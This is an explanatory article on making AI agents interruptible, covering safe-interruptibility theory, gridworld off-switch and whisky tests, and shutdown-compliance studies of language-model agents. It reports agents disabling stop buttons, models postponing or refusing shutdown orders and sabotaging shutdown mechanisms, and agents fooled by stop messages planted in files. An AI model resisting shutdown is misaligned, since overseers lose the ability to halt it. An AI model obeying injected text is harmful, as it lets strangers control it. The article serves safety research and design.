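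In other versions, the robot knows things that the person doesn't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that such private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist a stop. For instance, a robot may have detected that the lift behind it has failed, while the nurse who wants to halt it in the doorway doesn't know this. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies the case where both sides have private information and asking carries a penalty, so asking is wasteful when it can't change the decision.

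### A conditional incentive

The resistance argument shows that an agent has an incentive to avoid being stopped if it meets the four premises and its utility does not count interference itself as bad, so it does not predict that every planner will resist. In an earlier theorem, Thornley explicitly assumed that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about people's wishes would not fit this assumption. For example, a dog may prefer to keep something disgusting in its mouth, but prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to. A request to stop can also be evidence that carrying on would do harm.

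Thorstad mainly objects to using the argument to support claims about human extinction, which require agents to resist being switched off even when carrying on would be catastrophic. The criticism also applies to the smaller claim about the delivery robot, because designers can give a planner a strong preference for obeying stop requests. But the designers have to succeed, and an agent treats a stop request as evidence only under conditions like those of the off-switch game.

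Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, argue that shutting down will often score worse for a trained agent than staying on. They consider a new situation in which an agent can shut down or move to states that it can keep returning to. For any reward function that makes shutting down best, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of those other states produces a function that doesn't, provided the agent discounts the future only slightly. With four such states, each reward function that favours shutting down has four counterparts that don't. If training makes all of these functions equally likely, the agent favours shutting down at most one time in five.

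Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because trained systems apply what they have learned to new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a strong objection to the figure of one in five, but systems can also apply what they have learned in harmful ways. A robot that has learned to get around every obstacle may treat a nurse at the stop button as another obstacle.

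Engineers can check whether the premises hold for a particular planner. If a route planner only looks for the shortest path across a floor map, its model doesn't include being stopped, and it has no action that could disable a stop. But if the hospital adds a record of past delays, and some of those delays were stops, the planner has information it can use to avoid being stopped, like the planner in the earlier example that avoids one ward.

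## How learning algorithms respond to being interrupted

A delivery robot without a planner can still learn to avoid a ward where staff often stop it. A model-free learner keeps a score for each action, and every stop lowers the rewards used to calculate those scores.

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) demonstrated this with Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm. Their agent moved around a small grid, where it earned 10 points for each step on one square and lost a point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked a fixed route and sometimes pressed a stop button, which moved the agent away from the rewarded square until the person walked on. The agent could go to the button and disable it.

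Without interruptions, the trained agent scored 9,967 points in 1,000 steps. When the presses began only after training, its score fell to 5,655. It still never disabled the button, because nothing in its training had made that worthwhile. An agent that experienced presses during training learned to walk to the button, disable it and return to its square. It scored 9,945.

A hospital could therefore avoid the problem by using a robot that has finished learning, provided nobody interrupted it during training. But that robot can't adapt when a ward moves, which is why many designers would like it to keep learning at work, where people interrupt it.

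### Safe interruptibility

The hard part of making a learning agent interruptible is training it so that it does not learn to avoid its kill switch. Installing the switch is no technical challenge, so El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, say newspapers were misleading when they described early work on this problem as a big red button for dangerous AI.

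*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. On half of its trips outside it rains, and somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so the trip earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The owners still want the boxes from outside more, but their shutdowns have changed the task that the robot is learning.

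Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a policy that people temporarily impose on the agent, and not as an event in the world. When a nurse presses the button, the delivery robot follows a policy such as "brake and stay put", and its records show braking as its own action. The probability of each action is then:

θ*I* × (its probability under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ*I*) × (its probability under the agent's own policy)

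*I* is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and is 1 if somebody has just pressed the button. θ is the probability that the agent obeys such a call. An agent is safely interruptible if, for any pattern of interruptions and any policy people impose, θ can rise towards 1 over time while the agent still learns to act as well as possible for a world without interruptions. Such an agent comes to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have done so, and therefore has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

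θ has to start below 1 because a robot that always stops at a certain door never finds out what is behind it. One of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong prove to be sufficient, θ = 1 − 1/log *t*, still lets about 7% of button presses fail after a million steps. No hospital would accept that in an emergency stop. As El Mhamdi and colleagues point out, though, such slow schedules are designed for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. If nurses stop the robot at the door on only some trips, it can explore on the others, and the button can work every time.

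Safe interruptibility concerns only what the agent learns. Bengio and colleagues use "interruptibility" more broadly and also require that the agent cannot tamper with the mechanisms for stopping it.

### The price of ignoring interruptions

The definition excludes an agent that sounds ideal, one that earns as much as it can given that people will interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong show this with a small example, which fits the delivery robot if it has two possible jobs. Restocking shelves in the pharmacy earns 0.9 per step, and nobody ever stops it there. Ward deliveries earn 1 per step but take it through a doorway where staff stop it at least half the time, and a step on which they stop it earns nothing. With a discount of 0.5, the jobs are worth:

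Pharmacy: 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8

Ward, if nobody interrupts: 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2

Ward, with interruptions: less than 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + (0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 1.75

The last line accounts for an interruption only on the second step, so the true value is even lower. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays in the pharmacy, where nobody stops it. It doesn't touch the button, but in a world without interruptions its choice is worth 0.2 less than the best one. This gap never closes, so the agent does not meet the definition.

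A safely interruptible robot goes to the ward and collects less than 1.75 in reward. The hospital wants it to keep working where people can stop it, even though it gives up reward by doing so.

### Where interruptions enter the calculation

Q-learning and a similar algorithm, Sarsa, both store a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step they move this value part of the way towards a new estimate, by a fraction α:

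Q-learning: *Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max over *a*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) ]

Sarsa: *Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) ]

Here *r* is the reward for the step and *s*′ is the next state. The two updates differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa uses the value of the action *a*′ that the agent takes next. If a nurse stops the robot, *a*′ is "brake", and the low value of braking lowers the score of the move that brought the robot there.

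Suppose driving on from the ward's doorway is worth 10, and braking there is worth 0 because a porter then takes over the delivery. Nurses stop the robot at the doorway on 40% of trips, and γ is 0.9. If moving up to the doorway earns nothing in itself, its value settles at:

Q-learning: 0.9 × 10 = 9

Sarsa: 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0) = 5.4

If another errand is worth 7, the Q-learning robot still goes to the ward, while the Sarsa robot does the other errand. Neither robot has a model of the world. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and that Sarsa is not. They also give a simple fix, Safe Sarsa, which replaces the forced action in the update with one drawn from the agent's own policy. This restores the value of approaching the doorway to 9 in the example.

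The proof for Q-learning depends on what the robot records after a stop. If it records that it braked, it learns that braking at the doorway earns nothing, which is true and harmless. If it records the action it had chosen, "drive on", it learns that driving on succeeds only 60% of the time, and the value of approaching the doorway falls to 5.4, as it does with Sarsa. This probably explains why Riedl and Harrison's agent disabled its button although it used Q-learning. When the person moved the agent off its square, the learning algorithm recorded the move as an event in the world. A nurse who pushes a robot aside by hand creates the same difficulty, because the robot may have no motor command to record as its own.

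Riedl and Harrison proposed hiding the interruption from the learner. When somebody presses the button, the learner's sensors and controls switch to a simulation in which it carries on working and earning reward, while the person moves the real machine. After the person releases the button, a copy of the agent that cannot learn drives the machine back to its work before the learner is reconnected to the real world. In their grid experiment, the learner left the button alone and scored the full 9,967 points. When they reconnected the learner immediately, and also moved the button and removed the penalty for being elsewhere, it disabled the button every time. The method requires a simulation that the agent can't tell from reality, which is easy to build for a grid but very hard to build for a busy hospital ward.

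### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces two small test worlds that are now standard for studying how learning algorithms respond to being interrupted. In both, the agent loses a point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal.

In the off-switch world, the agent has to pass through a square that freezes it with a probability of 50%, for the rest of an episode of up to 100 steps. Stepping on a button elsewhere removes this risk. The direct route takes 8 steps and the route by the button 12, so the expected scores are:

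Direct route: 0.5 × (50 − 8) + 0.5 × (−100) = −29

Route by the button: 50 − 12 = 38

The designers want the agent to take the direct route anyway and accept the risk of being frozen.

In the whisky world, a flask of whisky stands on the way to the goal. Drinking the whisky earns the agent 5 points but makes 90% of its later actions random, so the agent takes much longer to reach the goal. Here the designers want the agent to anticipate the interference and walk around the flask.

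Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of deep neural network. A2C, which learns from the results of its own current policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a deep version of Q-learning, did not, although the researchers had to change the program so that it recorded the action actually taken when the freeze overrode Rainbow's choice. In the whisky world, Rainbow drank the whisky, while a version that used Sarsa's update walked around it.

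*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) explains this pattern with a modified-action Markov decision process. This adds a function to the ordinary decision process, *P*(*a* | π, *s*), which gives the probability that an agent with policy π ends up taking action *a* in state *s*. Without overrides, this is the probability that the policy gives to *a*. The function can represent a stop button, a speed limiter, a worn-out motor or the effects of whisky.

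In an ordinary decision process, the usual objectives of learning algorithms all lead to the same best policy. Langlois and Everitt prove that they come apart when something can override the agent:

- Reward maximisation looks for the policy that earns the most in practice. It takes every override into account, so the agent may steer away from places where overrides happen, or change its choices so as not to trigger one. Evolution strategies, which try out many variations of a policy and keep the best, work in this way.
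- Bellman optimality looks for values that satisfy the Bellman equation, which assumes that the agent takes the best action next. The override function does not appear in that equation, so the solution is the best policy for a world without overrides. Q-learning converges to it.
- Virtual policy value assumes that the next action comes from the agent's own policy. It leads to the same solution, and Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa, converges to it.
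- Empirical policy value uses the next action that the agent really takes, as ordinary Sarsa does. The agent allows for overrides at later steps but not for one on its present action. For some decision processes this objective has no solution at all.

They then trained one algorithm of each type in both worlds, with a smaller grid for the whisky:

| Algorithm | Objective | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
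|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | Reward maximisation | Yes | No |
| Q-learning | Bellman optimality | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Virtual policy value | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Empirical policy value | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved correctly in both test worlds. The agent should accept being frozen by a supervisor in one world and avoid the damage that makes it take random steps in the other. These call for opposite treatment of overrides, but each algorithm either allows for overrides or ignores them, and the rewards don't distinguish between the two cases. In a separate test with simulated oversight, the algorithms also differed in whether they learned to behave well only where a supervisor was checking.

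Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about the best policy, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is good evidence against that explanation because it learns about its own policy and still ignores overrides. However, some of its off-switch runs fluctuated between the two strategies.

Designers can get both behaviours from one algorithm by deciding separately how the agent records each kind of override. Suppose the delivery robot uses Q-learning. When a nurse stops it, the software should record "brake" as the action taken, so that the robot ignores the stop when learning. When its wheels slip on a wet floor, the software should record the command the robot gave, so that it learns to avoid wet floors. Langlois and Everitt point out that this works only if the override depends only on the current state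 and the chosen action, so it fails for a supervisor that inspects the whole policy before deciding whether to step in.

### The same choice with a world model

The effect of interruptions on a model-based learner also depends on whether its log records the actions it took or the actions it chose. Suppose the delivery robot learns its world model by counting and plans with the Bellman equation. It has tried to drive on from the doorway 100 times, and nurses have stopped it 40 times. If the log records the actions it took, it contains 60 cases of driving on, all of which ended at the ward, and 40 of braking. The model then gives driving on a success rate of 100%, approaching the doorway is worth 9, and the robot goes there. If the log records the actions it chose, the success rate is 60%, approaching the doorway is worth 5.4, and the same planner picks the errand worth 7 instead.

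The planner's objective also matters. Even with the right log, a planner could maximise reward by simulating complete trips under each policy, including how often people override the robot, and choosing the policy with the highest average. The robot would then learn to avoid the doorway.

Orseau and Armstrong's most general result also concerns a planner. This agent keeps a list of every deterministic world that a computer could simulate, plans as well as possible for the first one that fits everything it has observed, and occasionally explores at random. No real computer could run it. They prove that the agent is safely interruptible if θ rises as 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1), meaning that its average shortfall from the best uninterrupted policy shrinks to zero.

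They present this result as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because it would lower its expected reward. The result does show that great capability and long-range planning are not enough to produce resistance. The agent's models describe how the world responds to its actions, and an interruption counts as one of those actions, so the agent always plans as if it will follow its own policy from now on. But the proof covers only deterministic worlds and the very long run, and it establishes little about how the agent behaves before then.

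A world model makes a learner's response to interruptions easier to check, though it does not determine that response. An engineer can look up "drive on" at the doorway and see whether the model has learned to predict the stops. A table of *Q*-values shows only that approaching the doorway is worth 5.4, and a slow lift could produce the same value.

Agents also should not ignore scheduled interruptions, such as the cleaning stop at six. Orseau and Armstrong want agents to prepare for these without resisting them, and suspect this may need a completely different solution.

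Interruptions of other machines can also affect what a learner learns. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, since that keeps both cars moving fast. Nobody has interrupted Bob's car, so it has no forced action of its own to record, and it treats Adam's braking as part of its environment. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that agents that see only their own actions can still learn safely if they can detect interruptions and discard the experience gathered during them. Hospital robots that share corridors would need to signal to one another when somebody has stopped them.

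### Recent tests

Engineers of learning robots often install a safety filter, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares treating such a filter as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy. It proves that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same. In both cases the agent learns to do as well as it can with the filter in place, which is reasonable if the filter is permanent.

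The filter makes learning harder. If the limit is 1 metre per second, commands of 1.5 and 2 metres per second both produce a speed of 1 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn that 1.5 was closer to being safe. A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. This makes sense for a filter that prevents collisions, but if the same penalty applied when a nurse overrides the robot, it would teach the robot to avoid nurses. Even an automatic filter can fail when the agent has an incentive to avoid correction. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a trained filter.

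The proofs for Q-learning don't carry over to language models, because developers usually train them with policy-gradient methods, which make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Leike and colleagues list these methods among those that need modification to be safely interruptible, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether there is an easy way to do this.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of the test worlds to four language models, without training them on the task or explaining the rules. All four did well in the whisky world. In the off-switch world, the larger reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, had an almost perfect safety score of 41.27, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the freezing square for an object to collect and walked into it. The two GPT models had negative scores, so they often failed to reach the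 goal, and their results are little evidence of how they respond to off switches. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, but not in the off-switch world.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) came closer to testing how a language model learns from interruption. In each of three rounds, the model attempted a task three times, reflected on the results and rewrote its instructions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reflected on its rewards alone, it avoided the whisky but kept pressing the button, like ordinary Sarsa. It also pressed the button when it had fixed instructions and no chance to reflect. The prompt described how the grid worked, so in that case the model probably predicted the benefit of pressing the button rather than learning it from experience.

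Gallego then added a warning whenever the model did something unsafe, without saying why it was unsafe. With the warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted correctly in both worlds. Results for Gemini 3 Flash in the off-switch world were too noisy to show much, because random freezes cut short many of its few attempts. In a software version of the task, the agent could bypass a code review that might halt its work. Both models bypassed the review in every attempt of the final round with fixed instructions, but neither did with the warnings.

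These results are encouraging, but the warnings came from a program that could already identify which action disabled the interruption. The instructions Claude wrote for itself described the button as "a dangerous hazard" and the freezing square as safe to cross. They would keep Claude off the button in that grid, but they contain nothing about letting people stop it, so they wouldn't help with a different kind of switch.

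## Stopping agents in practice, from robots to language models

People can stop an agent from outside, whatever it does, or ask it to stop, which works only if it complies. Cutting the power to the delivery robot's motors is an enforced stop. Typing "please stop" to a language-model agent is usually a request, because the model reads the message along with the rest of its input and may still output another step of the task.

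The difference is what carries out the stop. A language model can act only through its harness. As Perez points out, the harness is conventional software, so its owner can halt the agent by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. Even a typed "stop" is enforced if the harness intercepts it and stops calling the model.

Agents of every architecture need an enforced stop, since any software can fail. How much people must also rely on asking the agent to stop depends on its design. A behaviour tree that starts by testing whether the stop button is released has a fixed response to the button, which an engineer can check. A planner or a trained network may receive the stop request as one input among many and give it too little weight. Yet requests are most useful for agents with complicated unfinished work. If a language-model agent has moved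 half the records in a database, it may be the only thing that can quickly put them in order. It is therefore sensible to ask the agent to stop and then, after a short fixed time, stop it by force.

### Three ways to stop a robot

Machine builders have long had a similar arrangement. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power at once.
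- Category 1 brakes the machine under control and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brakes the machine under control and leaves the power on.

Suppose the delivery robot is moving at 2 metres per second, and that without power its wheels turn freely and it slows by only half a metre per second each second. After a category 0 stop, it rolls for four seconds and covers 4 metres. If its motors can brake four times as hard, a category 1 stop takes one second and 1 metre. On a ramp, the robot might roll away once the power is off, unless it has a mechanical brake. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, so the motors can hold the robot in place.

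A category 0 stop doesn't depend on the robot's software, so it works with every architecture, even if the software has crashed. Category 1 relies on the controller for one more second, and category 2 relies on it for as long as the robot is stopped. If a fault has disabled the controller, it can't brake the robot, and a separate timer has to cut the power.

A safe halt can depend on fast reactive control. A two-legged robot that loses power in mid-step falls over, so its balancing reflexes have to keep running until both feet are down. Even an escalator can stop too abruptly. Perez describes a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which brings the steps to rest over as much as 60 inches (about 1.5 metres), while the emergency button takes effect immediately and can injure riders.

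Other stops need a plan. If someone presses the stop button while the delivery robot is halfway into a lift, the best place to stop may be a metre further on. Stopping a chemical plant is more serious, because cutting the power or closing the wrong valve can cause the gas release that the operators wanted to prevent. Engineers work out the right order for the shutdown steps in advance and install an automatic system that shuts valves when a measurement crosses a threshold. People do the planning beforehand, and the stop itself is reactive, much like the stored plans that Schoppers proposed for robots. The delivery robot could have a similar rule: "if in a lift doorway, drive forward one metre, then brake."

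Stored rules of this kind work only where someone has identified a safe state in advance. The European Union's AI Act assumes there is one, because it requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. *Regulating AI Agents* objects that an agent that takes irreversible actions may have no safe state to return to. A software agent that has sent half of a batch of payments is in that position.

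### Stop messages in the middle of a task

Language-model agents often receive a stop as a request, so it matters how often they comply. In October 2026, *ShutdownMod* reported tests of seven models. Each test took a record of an agent at work, cut it off at some point, added a stop message and asked a model to respond.

The researchers used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources. SWE-bench Verified contains real software bugs to fix, Terminal-Bench 2 contains command-line tasks, and SWE-chat contains recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents. The researchers tested seven models with six different messages at ten positions in the record of each task or session, for a total of 63,000 tests.

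One message simply told the agent to stop. Others said that a human overseer had called an emergency halt, that the computers were needed for an outage elsewhere, that a scheduled shutdown had begun, or that the team that requested the task had cancelled it. The last said that the agent had used 95% of its budget of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and told it to stop.

The model could stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse it. It could also first ask the harness to check the message's digital signature, which shows whether a trusted operator sent it. A response counted as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or carried on with the task. By that measure, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of the tests built from SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% of those from Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% of those from SWE-chat. The table gives the rates for each model, along with results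 from two further experiments that had no signature check:

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Stops on planted messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
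| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The highest failure rate with a signature check was Qwen's 11.7%, or about 350 failures in 3,000 tests. These rates would be far too high for an emergency stop, where even one failure in a hundred presses would be unacceptable.

The wording of the stop message affected how often agents complied. The cancellation notice produced the least non-compliance in all three sources, perhaps because it gives the agent no reason to finish the task. This fits the theoretical argument that an agent resists being stopped because stopping keeps it from its goal, though the messages also differed in other ways. The budget warning produced the most non-compliance on SWE-bench. Kimi treated one of these orders to stop as a deadline, writing that it had to apply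 its fix quickly "before running out of budget".

A separate language model classified the agents' stated reasons for not complying. On Terminal-Bench, agents called the request suspicious in 38.6% of non-compliant responses. Most of these came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check that would have shown whether the request was genuine. In another 22.0%, agents put the task first. On SWE-bench, 14.4% said that the work was nearly finished, but more than half gave no reason. On SWE-chat, putting the task first was the most common reason, at 25.8%. A further 18.5% agreed to stop but then chose the action for postponing, so some of the measured non-compliance there looks more like a mistake than resistance. The reasons agents stated may also differ from what caused their responses.

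Agents did not always comply, even after the message's sender had been confirmed. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the harness had confirmed the signature. In one SWE-bench test, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted its fix. A considerate employee might do the same, but an operator who has ordered a stop may have information the agent lacks.

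The effect of the message's timing varied. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the record to 1.2% near the end, where more responses mentioned that the work was nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it treated late requests as less suspicious.

The tests may understate the problem if models behave better when they recognise a test. Two other language models estimated how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Their estimates averaged about 95% or more for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, and 79% for SWE-chat, close to the 81% they gave transcripts of real use.

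The tests also measured only how agents responded to a stop message, and gave them no chance to prevent one from arriving. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues that gave models such a chance. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Moving the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, made most models more likely to resist. These tests put the models in contrived situations, so they show what models can do rather than how often they do it in ordinary work.

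### Stopping on the wrong message

The researchers first sent the same six messages as plain text, without the signature check. Without it, non-compliance was much higher for most models. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate was 47.5% without the check and 11.7% with it, and Fable 5's was 23.0% without it and zero with it. In 77% of the failures across both benchmarks, the agent carried on with its task without postponing or refusing.

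An agent that ignores an unsigned order to stop may be working correctly, because anyone who can put text in front of a language-model agent can write such an order, and obeying it would let strangers halt the agent at will. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the signature. The earlier version also lacked the instructions naming a trusted operator and the reminder that a check was available, which may have encouraged the models to take stop messages seriously.

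The researchers also tested whether agents would stop when they should keep going. They hid the overseer's emergency halt in material that the agent read during its work, such as code files and database results. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok 4.6 in 15, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. Models that obeyed unsigned orders more readily tended to be easier to fool. DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well on both tests, but 32 cases per model are too few for a firm ranking.

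An agent that obeys a stranger can do more damage than wasting a run. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to someone who had only changed their display name to the owner's.

A physical stop button largely avoids this dilemma. A person has to be beside the delivery robot to press it, and a wrong press usually only delays a delivery, so the hospital can let anyone use it without checking who they are. A written command to stop can work without anyone nearby. If the hospital replaces the robot's rules with a language model that reads signs through its camera, a poster saying "all robots halt here" could stop the robot. The robot would need a separate channel for genuine stops that nobody can imitate by writing on a wall.

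### Interrupting a model while it reasons

A user may want to stop a language model's written reasoning early or correct it partway through. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested both kinds of interruption on mathematics and programming problems. They cut off a model's reasoning at points from 10% to 90% of its normal length, inserted the interruption and let the model continue.

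In the time-constrained setting, the user wanted a faster answer. A hard interruption inserted the marker that ends the model's reasoning section, forcing it to answer at once. Models were generally more accurate the more reasoning they had completed, as a useful interruptible process should be. But after early interruptions they often continued reasoning inside their answers, which became up to ten times as long. A softer interruption asked the model to hurry. Models usually complied, but on harder problems some abandoned their reasoning and immediately gave a wrong answer, which accounted for over 90% of the new errors.

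In the update-driven setting, the problem changed while the model was reasoning. For instance, the researchers altered a value in a mathematics problem and supplied the correct one midway, so a model that ignored the correction would get the answer wrong. Accuracy dropped by up to 60% when updates arrived late. In about 80% of the errors, the model failed to check the new information and work it into its reasoning. Adding brief guidance removed the loss on two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on harder mathematics and on programming.

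The hard interruption shows that a stop can appear enforced but still depend on the model's compliance. The software closed the reasoning section but kept requesting text from the model, which used that text to continue reasoning. To halt the model for certain, the software has to stop requesting output.

These results cover single answers rather than agents with tools. The main tests used three models with downloadable weights, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, which are small by current standards. Wu and colleagues could not run the same tests on closed models, whose interfaces do not let users interrupt reasoning to add information. But late corrections caused trouble even on fixed problems with definite answers, so it would be unwise to assume that an agent midway through a long job will handle a correction well.

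### Why these results do not rank the architectures

Neither study supports the conclusion that agents which reason or plan are harder to stop than reactive ones, because neither tested a reactive agent on the same tasks. A behaviour tree would have halted at every stop message that its designer had included as a condition, but it could not have repaired the software faults.

The seven models in *ShutdownMod* are all language models, and within each source they worked through the same harness, yet their non-compliance rates on Terminal-Bench ranged from zero to 11.7%. Knowing that an agent is a language model is therefore little help in predicting how reliably it stops. Differences in training probably matter a good deal, although the study did not test this.

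The results also can't show whether the behavior came from prediction or habit. Kimi's remark about its unsubmitted fix sounds like a comparison of outcomes, but a trained habit of finishing jobs could also produce it. A better test would compare three versions of the delivery robot, one run by rules, one by a planner and one by a language model. Each would have the same trips, the same stops and the same means of avoiding the button.

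The case for an enforced stop holds without such a comparison. If a stop message works only when the agent chooses to act on it, its reliability depends on everything that influences that choice, including the wording of the message and what the agent is doing at the time.

### Halts outside the agent's reasoning

The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes interruptibility among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Bengio and colleagues advise developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms into the surrounding system, outside the agent's reasoning loop. They cite Singapore's guidance on OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent. The guidance recommends running kill switches on a separate layer that the agent cannot alter. Huawei's rules for its HarmonyOS operating system forbid agents from disabling the "back" key or the functions that end a process.

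The principle also calls for milder interventions than full shutdown, so operators should be able to slow, pause or isolate an agent before terminating it, depending on how serious the problem is. They might first limit the delivery robot to walking pace, then hold it at the next safe place, then block its access to lifts and automatic doors, and cut its power only as a last resort. Whoever controls the environment an agent runs in is also responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary.

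OpenAI has built a large system of this kind for its own research. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for the company's models from training to public release. Models are trained without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

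A central system called Control Room carries out the stops, halting a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes the steps. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay arises because this software temporarily stores permissions. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and eventually make stops immediate.

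If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until service returns. Train brakes that engage when air pressure fails work the same way. An agent gains nothing by disabling such a system, because that stops the agent too.

Thirty-five seconds is quick for a computing job that may run for days, but too slow for the delivery robot, which would travel 70 metres down a corridor in that time. It may also be too slow for an agent that can do serious damage with a few commands. Refusing further output does not cancel a command the agent has already sent. Perez makes a similar point about agents spread over several services, where a halt at one site can leave the activity running at another, and tasks the agent has already scheduled may still start hours later. Operators have to find and cancel these separately.

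### Stops that do not need a person

Laws and guidelines often describe a person watching a system and pressing a button to stop it. Perez argues that a stop "need not run through a human at all", and that requiring a human can put the weakest part of the system in the most important place. People lose attention during long monitoring and may defer to a machine that is wrong. Airline pilots, for example, must break off a landing and go around if the approach is unstable. In a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites, they did so in only about 3% of such approaches, although the manoeuvre was available.

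A machine can instead stop itself and then call a person. Some aircraft go further and override pilot inputs that would take the aircraft outside its safe limits. A chemical plant's automatic shutdown needs no human decision once a measurement crosses its threshold. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's monitoring models can similarly pause a research job without waiting for an employee to read the alert.

Perez's argument is persuasive for dangers that develop faster than people can react, if designers can specify in advance what should trigger the stop. *Regulating AI Agents* questions whether they always can, since an agent in a new situation may cause harm that no trigger covers. A simple trigger, such as a bumper switch that cuts the delivery robot's power, is easy to test but covers only collisions. A monitoring model can recognise many more kinds of trouble, but it can also miss some or stop harmless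 work. Attackers can also target automatic stops. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software that attackers had built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers.

Automatic stops should therefore supplement the button rather than replace it. A nurse may see that the robot is about to deliver medicine to a patient who has just been moved, which a bumper switch cannot detect.

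Perez also examined about 1,200 recorded incidents of harm from AI and had two language models classify them independently. In roughly 80%, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible in principle, physical and agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while systems that caused informational or economic harm mostly had the means but no one with clear authority to use them. These figures do not measure how often stops succeed, because a database of harmful incidents may omit cases where a stop prevented all harm.

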